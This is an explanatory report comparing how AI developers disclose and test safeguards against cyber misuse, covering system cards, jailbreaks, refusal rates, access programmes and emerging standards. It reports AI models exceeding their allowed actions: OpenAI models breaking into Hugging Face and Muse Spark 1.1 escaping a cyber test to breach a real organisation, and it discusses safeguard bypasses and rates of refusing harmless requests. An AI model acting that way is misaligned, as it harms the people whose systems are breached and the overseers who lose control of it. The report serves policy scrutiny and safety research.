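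Anthropic later relaxed one restriction by letting users of Claude Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, as Claude Opus 5 does. This helps programmers check their own work, but it also helps attackers, because much source code is public. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests. The description of Fable 5 is therefore no longer an accurate guide to what the public version allows.

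### The Amazon bypass

Anthropic's most detailed account of a weakness is of the bypass that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5. The model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

To find out how serious this was, Anthropic gave the same flaws to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

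The comparison with weaker models is a good way to judge the harm from the flaws in Amazon's report, because the bypass added little if an attacker could get the same result from a weaker model. It is less useful for judging the technique itself, which someone else might have used to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic decided to train a new classifier against the technique, even if the original examples were harmless.

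Anthropic disclosed more about this bypass than OpenAI did about the new jailbreaks it found in Astra. Anthropic said who found the bypass, what the model did, which other models could do the same and how well the new classifier works. The cases differ somewhat, because outsiders found the Fable 5 bypass after release, while OpenAI found its jailbreaks in its own tests. Still, Anthropic's account shows that a developer can explain how serious a weakness was without publishing instructions for exploiting it.

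### How the two companies treat legitimate users

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that they block some harmless work. OpenAI measures how many defensive tasks its models complete with and without special access. Anthropic instead explains the policy behind its mistakes, which includes a wide safety margin. SecurityBrief UK notes that this margin blocks some prompts that might be harmless.

A security team can use OpenAI's figures to predict what it will lose without approval. Anthropic's four classes of request make it clearer why a particular request might fail. A developer could publish both kinds of information, along with the share of ordinary users its safeguards interrupt each week. That share would matter most to people outside the security industry.

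Access terms also differ for independent researchers. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as of October 2026, an individual can get approval for defensive work, but only organisations can apply to develop exploits. OpenAI lets verified individuals request Daybreak Blue, under which Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits. A freelance researcher who needs to prove a flaw to a software maker may therefore have a better chance with OpenAI, depending on how quickly the company expands access. However, individuals are harder for OpenAI to vet because they have no employer to confirm what the work is for.

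Anthropic publishes more of its access conditions than OpenAI, including target waiting times, limits on the number of users and the evidence that applicants need. OpenAI's system card explains the principles of Daybreak, such as stronger verification in return for more access, but gives less practical detail.

### Google

Google's framework covers the first item on the checklist in general terms. Google DeepMind promises to check throughout a model's life whether it has reached one of the framework's capability levels, and to prepare safeguards in advance. It also uses early-warning thresholds, which are test results that suggest a model is approaching a level. Early warnings are useful because safeguards may take months to build and test, and a model's abilities can improve sharply between rounds of testing.

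A report that a model had set off an early warning would show outsiders that Google had anticipated the danger, but not that the model had crossed the level. News coverage can easily confuse the two. The difference matters for Google in particular because its main cyber level, at least in version 3.0 of the framework, depends on expected harm, which a test score can't determine. To assess Google's judgement, a reader would need the test results, the early-warning score and Google's reasoning for its harm estimate.

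The remaining checklist items, which are refusal rates, outside tests and blocked users, concern particular models, so a framework can't cover them. Google's answers on Gemini 4 belong in its reports on that model, and its findings about real attackers belong in its threat intelligence reports. It would therefore be unfair to rank Google above or below the other two companies based on its framework alone.

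### Misuse found after release

System cards contain little information about real misuse because developers write them before most attackers have used the model. OpenAI has revised the Astra card several times since release, with the last listed change dated 29 September 2026. The changes concern alignment tests, health results and new products, and none adds a case of cyber misuse. This is very weak evidence about whether misuse occurred, since developers usually publish such cases in separate threat reports.

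The November 2025 case described earlier, in which an attacker automated most of a break-in, came from one of these reports, published by Anthropic. The report showed that Anthropic's safeguards had failed to stop a serious attack, and it gave other companies a concrete example to prepare for. It also showed how attackers combine a model with their own decisions more clearly than most laboratory tests could have.

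Threat reports depend on what a developer notices, and when. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI's own models carried out the break-in without authorisation, and the company had far more information about them than it has about most customers. An attacker who was trying to hide could be even harder to spot.

A threat report reveals most about safeguards when the developer names the model, says which safeguard failed and explains how it discovered the attack. Readers can then compare the case with the promises in the system card. If the report doesn't name the model, they can't tell whether the attacker got past the current safeguards or ones the developer had already replaced.

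### How the disclosures compare

In the table, "partly disclosed" means the company has published at least part of an answer. "Not found" applies only to the document named in the entry, so the company may have published the answer elsewhere or have it internally. The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's absence doesn't mean that Google discloses less.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
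|---|---|---|
| Threshold finding | Disclosed. Astra is Critical, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna are High (OpenAI, September 2026). Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical (Mowshowitz, November 2026). | Partly disclosed. Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8, but the Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold (Anthropic, June 2026). |
| Safeguard layers | Disclosed, in a summary of a longer internal report (OpenAI, September 2026). | Disclosed. Two-stage classifiers send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 (SC Media, June 2026). |
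| Measured performance | Partly disclosed. Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks. Number of prompts not found in the system card (OpenAI, September 2026). | Partly disclosed. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests (Anthropic, June 2026). |
| Wrongly blocked users | Partly disclosed. Standard Astra completes 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks. Share of ordinary users affected not found in the system card (OpenAI, September 2026). | Partly disclosed. Anthropic admits that a wide safety margin blocks some harmless prompts (SecurityBrief UK, July 2026). |
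| Outside testers | Partly disclosed. Irregular tested Astra's abilities, and four firms attacked its safeguards. Names of the four not found in the system card (OpenAI, September 2026). | Partly disclosed. Outsiders attacked the cyber safeguards before release (Anthropic, June 2026), and Amazon found a bypass afterwards (Anthropic, June 2026). |
| Access terms | Partly disclosed. Organisations and verified individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue. List of restricted countries not found in the system card (OpenAI, September 2026). | Disclosed. The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers with published conditions (Anthropic, October 2026). |
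| Remaining weaknesses | Partly disclosed. New jailbreaks helped with exploits until OpenAI added protections. Number of jailbreaks not found in the system card (OpenAI, September 2026). | Disclosed for the Amazon bypass, with a comparison against weaker models (Anthropic, June 2026). |
| Misuse found after release | Not found in the Astra system card, as revised to 29 September 2026 (OpenAI). | Partly disclosed. An attacker automated most of a break-in (Anthropic, November 2025). |

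## What do other developers disclose about their cyber safeguards?

Meta publishes detailed cyber results for its Muse models, including a figure that OpenAI's card for Astra lacks. Most other developers have published less, partly because of how they do business. A company that gives away its model's weights, or rents out computers that run other companies' models, can't use all the safeguards available to a company that serves its own model from its own machines.

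### Meta's Muse models

Meta released its newest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), developers can use Muse Wonder through an API, while Muse Wonder Full is open only to subscribers to Meta's coding tool. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that the model card covers cyber attacks and that Meta rates the risk left after safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta promised a fuller safety report "soon". Its framework requires one "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but not necessarily on the day of release.

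Meta's detailed results are for an earlier model and appear in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published on 9 July 2026. Meta tested that model without safeguards and decided that it couldn't rule out a High rating for cybersecurity. In one passage, however, Meta states that the model "demonstrated capabilities" at that level. It is therefore unclear whether Meta found High capability or only failed to rule it out, but it did add safeguards.

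Meta also ran its refusal tests on competitors' models.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, Cyber Misuse Chat | 2.8% | 39.1% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Successful attacks, Catastrophic Cyber Misuse | 3.9% | 18.1% | 20.1% | 3.1% |
| Successful attacks, Poly-Guard Bench | 6.9% | 48.4% | 28.1% | 46.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, Cyber Misuse Chat | 5.7% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

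The last row shows how often each model refuses harmless cyber requests, a figure missing from OpenAI's card. Out of 1,000 requests like those in the test, Muse Spark 1.1 would refuse 57 and GPT-5.5 would refuse 13. Meta has nearly halved the rate since Muse Spark 1.0, which would have refused 110, but its model still refuses more than the other three. Its lead in the other rows probably comes partly from this tendency to refuse.

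Differences in policy may explain some of the rest. If a competitor deliberately lets its model answer a dual-use question that Meta forbids, Meta's test may count the answer as a successful attack. Like Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, the Muse Spark 1.1 results are for the model without the finished product's additional safeguards. The two companies used different prompts, so these figures don't show which model resists attackers better.

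Meta describes its other safeguards only broadly. It tries to deter persistent attackers and looks for long-term patterns in users' activity. In its section on biology, it explains that listing all its safeguards would weaken them. It also warns that products built on its model will have different protections, and recommends that developers add their own.

The outside evidence is mostly about what the models can do. Irregular, which tested Astra, also worked with Meta. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the first Muse Spark sometimes broke into a system but couldn't complete a full attack. Its *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes later tests of long attacks and individual skills. These results help readers check the company's threshold finding, but they don't measure how well Meta's safeguards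 stop criminals.

Meta has disclosed one serious cyber incident. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a cyber test and broken into a real organisation's systems. Like the Hugging Face break-in, this was an unauthorised action by the model rather than a case of misuse.

### How outcome-based levels change Meta's reports

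Meta published version 2 of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The framework starts from outcomes Meta wants to prevent, such as a cyber attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta then works out how an attacker could bring about each outcome and which abilities a model would have to contribute.

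Meta first tests models on simple hacking challenges. If a model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and can't release it until it has undergone harder tests. These include breaking into a network of several computers with standard defences. Meta confirms the High rating if, for example, the model completes one such break-in within ten tries without setting off an alarm.

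This rule helps explain why Meta couldn't clear Muse Spark 1.1. The model solved 92.9% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on the first try. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, it succeeded only 0.5% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. Even at a 0.5% success rate, a model has about a 5% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Over a large set of challenges, at least one success becomes fairly likely.

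Meta also reports on a wider range of misuse because it starts from outcomes. One of its cyber outcomes is large-scale fraud, so it tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or access. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern technical attacks, so a model could become very good at defrauding people without crossing them.

Meta's headline rating can mislead. Meta rates a model's risk again after adding safeguards, and the rating depends on how it plans to release the model. Its summary therefore rates Muse Spark 1.1 "moderate or lower", even though Meta couldn't rule out High ability. This rating isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, which describes the model's ability before safeguards and stays the same if the safeguards improve.

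Meta is also less specific about cyber safeguards than about biological ones. On one biology test, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time overall, and at least 40% of the time under each typical kind of attack. For cyber misuse, Meta requires only that a model "consistently refuses" high-risk requests. Meta will consider special access for defenders, such as large software providers and widely used open-source projects, but sets no conditions or waiting times like those in Anthropic's programme.

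Version 2 also changed Meta's commitment for models at its critical level. Meta had promised to stop development if it couldn't reduce the risk. It may now continue "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

### When anyone can download the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of the safeguards described so far, so its last dependable safeguard is the decision whether to publish. After publication, people can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, and the developer can't ban users or withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous jailbreak.

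The disclosure checklist therefore has to differ for open weights. A refusal rate matters less than how capable the model becomes after someone has trained the refusals away. Low misuse figures mean little because the developer can't observe misuse. Before an open release, Meta assumes that attackers can retrain the model, and it trains the model on dangerous skills itself to estimate how capable they could make it.

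Meta used to publish the weights of its leading models. Muse Spark was its first frontier model without open weights (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*). When Muse Wonder came out, Meta hadn't said whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026).

Meta still gives away smaller models. In August 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a good home computer without an internet connection. According to a copy of the model card in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model falls outside Meta's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta ran biology tests anyway, but it "inferred" a cyber rating of moderate or lower because Muse Spark 1.0 had that rating and was broadly stronger.

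The inference from Muse Spark 1.0 to the smaller Muse Glimmer is reasonable for Muse Glimmer as Meta released it. It is weaker for versions that users retrain, because Muse Spark 1.0 ran on Meta's servers, where users couldn't retrain it. The framework calls for extra tests of open-weight models because users can retrain them, but those tests aren't mandatory for a model that Meta has placed outside the framework. A cyber test of a retrained Muse Glimmer would have been much better evidence than a comparison with Muse Spark 1.0.

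Open weights also have security benefits. Outsiders can examine the model directly instead of relying on the developer's report, and defenders can use it on confidential material without sending anything to another company. Hugging Face did this when commercial services blocked its emergency work. Attackers can do the same, though, and publishing the weights is irreversible.

### xAI

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, replaced xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) with a new version on 30 June 2026. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company is frank about the danger. It writes that frontier models can already provide "meaningful uplift" in studying targets, developing exploits and running attacks, both for beginners and for state-backed hackers.

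xAI trains its models to refuse requests whose purpose is a cyber attack, and it adds moderation filters and monitoring. But the framework doesn't explain how xAI would tell an attacker from a legitimate penetration tester. When it lists its safeguards in more detail, xAI describes classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, without mentioning cyber attacks.

In its framework's section on cyber attacks, xAI doesn't name any benchmark or give a score that would trigger stronger safeguards. It says only that it uses "a set of benchmarks" for cyber ability, refusals and the detection of malicious intent. Even with Grok's test results, an outsider would struggle to tell whether xAI had followed its own rules.

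xAI now promises to develop and release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is clearer than its 2025 framework, in which METR found no condition for halting development. xAI may also give only trusted partners and government agencies access to a model's full abilities, but it doesn't describe how a defender would qualify.

As with Google, results for particular models belong in separate reports, so the lack of figures in xAI's framework doesn't indicate how well Grok's safeguards work.

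### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and also run cloud services that offer other companies' models. If a criminal uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, Anthropic has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and published its system card, while Amazon has the customer's billing details and can close the account. Neither company has all the information that would help it recognise an attacker.

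This division makes disclosure harder to follow. The maker can describe a safeguard that works differently on another company's cloud, and the host can publish a framework that covers only the models it built. A customer would need to know which company keeps the records, which one reviews suspicious activity and how quickly they warn each other to find out who would notice an attack.

Hosts can also improve safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did when they found the Fable 5 bypass. A host has good reason to look for such weaknesses, since attacks through its cloud could harm its other customers.

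Both companies have frameworks with cyber thresholds for their own models. Microsoft's February 2026 framework applies its strictest process to highly capable models, and the company's general AI rules cover the rest. Microsoft expects to revise the document "significantly" as models and tests improve. As with xAI, neither company's framework is enough to determine how well the safeguards on a particular model work.

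### NVIDIA, Cohere and Mistral

According to METR, NVIDIA and Cohere have frameworks without capability thresholds. Even if the companies publish test scores, readers can't use them to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

NVIDIA's and Cohere's businesses partly explain what they disclose about their cyber safeguards. NVIDIA mainly sells the chips that run AI models, and it publishes weights that customers can use on their own machines. Cohere sells to businesses and often installs its models inside a customer's private systems. Like a developer of open weights, it may be unable to read the requests there, but it knows who the customer is and can set conditions in a contract. This protects well against anonymous criminals but poorly against a dishonest employee of the customer. Either company could still test what its models can do and state which results would concern it.

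Mistral, a French company that also publishes model weights, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, still urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most capable models give regulators a framework. Mistral may therefore have internal rules that it hasn't published, but customers and researchers can't examine them.

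### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no safety frameworks. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments. The institute still credits Z.ai with useful arrangements for responding to incidents and Alibaba with safety work by two separate teams. Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey.

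In China, national rules require some of the safeguards that companies elsewhere set out in their own frameworks. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. If it discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must take action, such as restricting or closing the account, and must also keep records and inform the authorities. A DeepSeek user in China who tries to plan a computer break-in can therefore face monitoring and a ban, even though DeepSeek has no framework that commits it to either.

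A technical standard from February 2024 adds pass marks, under which a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. But the standard is mostly about political, discriminatory and otherwise illegal content, so a good result is weak evidence of whether a model would write an exploit. Companies show their results to regulators but don't have to publish them.

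In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed joint safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about safety. The commitments resemble those made at Seoul but don't require each company to publish thresholds at which it would stop developing or deploying a model.

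China's official AI safety guidance also lists cyber misuse as a risk, including automated searches for software flaws. Chinese research covers severe risks too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes tests for self-replication and for collusion between AI systems. A research institute's tests can't replace a developer's own account of its safeguards, but readers who look only for company frameworks in English will miss much of the Chinese work.

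The largest gap concerns models with downloadable weights, which all three companies have published. China's rules for public services don't cover a copy that someone runs privately in another country, so the security assessment and the duty to close accounts offer little protection against misuse of that copy. Chinese rules also don't require companies to publish how well a model can attack computers after someone has removed its refusals, which is what outsiders most need to know.

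### The checklist for four developers

The table covers the four developers whose frameworks answer the most items. "Needs a model report" marks items that a framework can't answer because they depend on the particular model.

| Item | Meta | xAI | Microsoft and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of sources | Framework, April 2026. Muse Spark 1.1 report, July 2026. Pogorelec on Muse Wonder, October 2026. | Framework, June 2026 | METR, December 2025. Frontier Model Forum and Microsoft's framework, February 2026. |
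| Threshold finding | Disclosed. Meta couldn't rule out High for Muse Spark 1.1. | Needs a model report. The cyber section gives no score. | Thresholds disclosed. Findings need a model report. |
| Safeguard layers | Partly disclosed. Refusals and monitoring of users. | Partly disclosed. Refusals, filters and monitoring. | Partly disclosed, in general terms |
| Measured performance | Disclosed. 2.8% to 6.9% of attacks succeeded in three tests. | Needs a model report | Needs a model report |
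| Wrongly blocked users | Disclosed. 5.7% of harmless cyber requests refused in one test. | Needs a model report | Needs a model report |
| Outside testers | Partly disclosed. Irregular tested cyber ability. | Needs a model report | Needs a model report |
| Access terms | Partly disclosed. Meta will consider special access for defenders. | Partly disclosed. Full abilities may go only to trusted parties. | Depends on the model and on who made it |
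| Remaining weaknesses | Partly disclosed. Products built on the model may lack Meta's safeguards. | Needs a model report | Needs a model report |
| Misuse found after release | The August 2026 break-in was an unauthorised model action. | xAI promises to report incidents to authorities when the law requires it. | Needs later reports on misuse |

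## Which practices count as industry standard?

A developer that calls a safeguard "industry standard" implies that careful companies already use it. Customers judge developers by such claims, and laws such as California's SB 53 refer to industry best practice. But "industry standard" can mean that most developers promise a practice, that most demonstrably follow it, or that a recognised body recommends it.

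These tests can give different results. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison commit developers to safeguards on released models, but that is little evidence that the safeguards work. By contrast, the leading companies publish reports on real misuse whether or not their frameworks require it.

The answer also depends on which companies count as the industry. METR looked only at developers with published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers, including several without a published framework, and the Frontier Model Forum has six members. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are in all three groups. So even if every Forum member follows a practice, only half of the developers on METR's list may follow it.

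### Who could set a standard

The Forum is the most obvious candidate. Its executive director described it to the US Congress as an industry-supported nonprofit with a policy against lobbying (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). It has put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations, and has written more about cyber misuse than the other candidates, mainly in its February 2026 report on cyber risks. The Frontier Model Forum's earlier *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covered cyber threats alongside other dangers and called safeguards of this kind "nascent".

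According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts review all the Forum's cyber material before publication because some of it could help attackers. This is a sensible precaution, but the Forum may know more than it publishes, and outsiders can't hold a company to unpublished guidance.

Formal standards bodies have only started work in this area. Meserole points to a project called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" at INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards. In May 2026, the project's number was still 594-202x, with the year left open. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, but it deals with making agents secure and compatible, not with stopping criminals who use them.

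Government institutes have mostly tested models. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated network that a version of GPT-5.5 broke through, and it tested OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart before the model's release in 2024. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), which the British institute published, provides a template for a safety case on cyber risk. It uses an "inability argument", the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm. A developer can't use that argument for a model like Astra and needs to show instead that its safeguards work.

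In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to release it. The public therefore can't check a developer's tests against what could have become the first official standard for cyber testing.

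### How common each practice is

The table calls a practice near-universal if at least three-quarters of the developers covered by the best available count promise it. It calls a practice common among the leaders if at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow it. Those three had the highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The table calls all other practices rare.

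| Practice | Who promises it | Who visibly does it | Who recommends it | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming cyber attacks as a severe risk | 10 of 12 frameworks (METR, December 2025) | Same as the promise | Frontier Model Forum | Near-universal |
| Testing before release | 9 of 12 set times for tests (METR) | 5 of 6 Forum members have published cyber tests | Frontier Model Forum | Near-universal |
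| Layered safeguards | 12 of 12 promise safeguards of some kind (METR) | Most say they do, with mixed results in outside tests | Frontier Model Forum, without a set combination | Near-universal |
| Sharing threats with other developers | All 6 Forum members | Hidden from outsiders | Meserole | Common among the leaders |
| Public misuse reports | No count found | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | No formal standard found | Common among the leaders |
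| Outside red-teaming of safeguards | No count found | Anthropic, OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum | Common among the leaders |
| Trusted access for defenders | No count found | Anthropic, OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum describes pilots | Common among the leaders |
| Published robustness figures | No count found | OpenAI, Meta and, in part, Anthropic | No formal standard found | Common among the leaders |
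| Numerical limits on cyber risk | None of the Forum members' listed thresholds | None found | Future of Life Institute wants measurable thresholds | Rare |
| An outside party able to block a release | None found | None found as a company practice | No formal standard found | Rare |

In METR's comparison, ten of the twelve frameworks name cyber attacks. Of the other two, Cohere's mentions only malware and Naver's mentions neither. Anthropic's was among the ten, but version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer lists cyber operations. If no other developer has changed its framework, the count is now nine voluntary frameworks, or ten if Anthropic's compliance framework is included.

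The best evidence on whether cyber testing is standard is the Frontier Model Forum's list of published cyber evaluations. It includes work by every member except Microsoft, which has cited a cyber benchmark in its own documents. The list doesn't show how long before release each test took place, or whether the result could have changed the company's plans. METR's nine frameworks are also imprecise evidence, since some set a schedule for tests in general rather than cyber tests specifically.

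Layered safeguards easily count as industry standard if the test is what developers promise, but the evidence that they work is much weaker. In July 2026 the safety nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models under the same conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, and only $24 in Grok's weakest area. The tests covered high-risk misuse in general, so these costs may not apply to cyber misuse.

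FAR.AI used the results to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with a known defence. Relying on existing practice is a good way to set a minimum, because no company can call the measures impractical. However, a standard set this way can't require anything beyond what the best developers already do.

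### What the leading companies share

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish accounts of real misuse. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Anthropic's reports from March and August 2025, which describe how people tried to exploit Claude, how the company caught them and what it did next. In its 2026 index, the institute credits OpenAI with regularly publishing similar reports, and Meserole cites two from Google's threat intelligence group. The companies don't have to follow a common format, so readers can't add up the cases or compare the companies' detection rates.

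Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information privately. In March 2025 they signed an agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, including jailbreaks (*FMF Information Sharing*). But xAI, Mistral and the large Chinese developers aren't members, and attackers can switch to their models.

Outside red-teaming and trusted access are less settled as standard practices than their placement suggests. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that firms work with outside assessors "in some cases" and that "some developers" are piloting access programmes for defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI have since expanded their programmes. Meta has said it will consider special access, which isn't enough to count as adopting the practice.

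Giving outsiders a way to report jailbreaks is a related practice and about as common. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route. The Future of Life Institute, however, credits Meta with rewarding reports of flaws related to catastrophic risks. Even where a route exists, the developer decides how serious the report is and when to fix the problem. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describes the experience of reporting as uneven, even with personal contacts at several developers.

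Leading companies commonly publish robustness figures, but the shared practice is only to publish some number, which helps readers little. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro held up best of the four models in Meta's test of catastrophic cyber misuse, yet FAR.AI broke it with few resources. Both results can be true because the prompts, the attackers and probably the topics differed.

### What almost nobody does

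A numerical risk limit would state how much expected harm a developer is prepared to accept. It differs from a pass mark on a test, such as the one Meta sets for its hacking challenges, because the test measures the model and not the harm. METR noted in 2025 that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, but those also measure the model.

The Frontier Model Forum says that risk thresholds are hard to implement reliably because future risks are uncertain. Suppose, for example, that 200 criminal groups each attempt ten break-ins a year, and a model raises their success rate from 1% to 2%. That adds 20 successful break-ins a year, which at $5 million each cause $100 million of extra damage. If the developer has underestimated all four inputs (groups, attempts, added success rate and damage per break-in) by a factor of three, the real figure is $8.1 billion a year. A developer with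 a limit of $1 billion a year would have released the model in good faith, and the damage would have been about eight times that limit.

This is a strong objection to relying on a risk limit alone, but a weaker reason for having no numbers at all, because others can find mistakes in estimates that a developer writes down. The Future of Life Institute recommends measurable thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

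No developer appears to have given an outside party the power to block a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report in certain cases, but the trust is part of the company's governance. The Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

The US government has shown that an outsider can cause a developer to suspend a model. On 12 June 2026 it applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. But Fable 5 was already public, and the government acted on its own authority. The order is an example of what a state can do in an emergency, so it isn't evidence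 of what developers accept as normal.

### Is there an "emerging industry consensus"?

The Forum says that its February 2026 report "highlights emerging industry consensus" on cyber thresholds, how to evaluate them and how to reduce the risk. It bases this on discussions among experts at its member firms, so the claim covers only six companies. Five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded are outside the Forum, and they received the five lowest grades. Any agreement among the members may not extend to those five developers.

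Even members of the Frontier Model Forum agree less as the questions become more practical. They broadly agree on which abilities are dangerous, but the Forum claims only a "preliminary consensus" that developers should combine several evaluations. Its partial list of cyber benchmarks has nine entries, seven of which are cited by only one company each. The Forum also states that it "does not prescribe an ideal combination of techniques" for safeguards, and that many of these techniques need more research to show that they work.

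A developer can cite the Forum for the view that autonomous cyber attacks are a severe risk, or that several safeguards are better than one, but not for the claim that the developer's own set of safeguards is sufficient. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reaches a similar conclusion about biology, where safeguards have had more attention. It warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare between models.

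Developers can also converge on weaker commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. If "industry standard" means whatever most leading developers promise, these four companies still meet it after weakening their pledges together.

The best defence of the Forum's role is that only the developers who run these models know which safeguards work. They see the attacks, the false alarms and the model's internal activity, and they can't safely publish all of it. A standard written without their input might require a classifier that sounds reassuring but fails in practice.

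I think this argument supports consulting developers much more than it supports letting them decide what is sufficient.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that internal testers may have blind spots because of their organisation's biases, and notes that outside firms see attack patterns across several companies' models. FAR.AI's results fit that warning, since outsiders cheaply found weaknesses that two large developers had left open. Microsoft, a Forum member, proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026). It wants governments to build on emerging industry practices while keeping authority over the requirements.

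### Shared ways to rate jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are the area where developers have made the most progress towards a common measure. After the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic said it would work with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity score and a shared playbook for responding (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then published its draft scale, noting that no agreed framework existed. On 1 September, OpenAI said it was defining a common rating system with industry partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum had proposed one by 10 November.

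Ferreira compares the Forum's proposal to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The proposal grades a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Those criteria closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft, which also considers how easily an attacker could discover the technique.

Some of the rules in Anthropic's draft would make it harder for a company to play down a problem. The calculated score is a minimum, so a developer can rate a jailbreak above its score but not below it. It might raise the rating if the jailbreak has no quick fix or exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software.

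A common scale would let two companies describe the same jailbreak in the same terms, and would help researchers like Gleave make their case when a developer disputes a report. Companies would still need to agree on the playbook to settle how quickly a developer must respond and what rating should delay a release.

Independent groups are working on the related problem of comparing whole models. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a benchmark that scores a system under normal conditions, attacks it with standard jailbreaks and scores it again by the same criteria. The drop in score measures how much protection the attacks remove. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) launches an index that also counts whether a model answers harmless requests. Both use common attack techniques, so they are better at exposing weak safeguards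 than at proving that strong ones would stop an expert.
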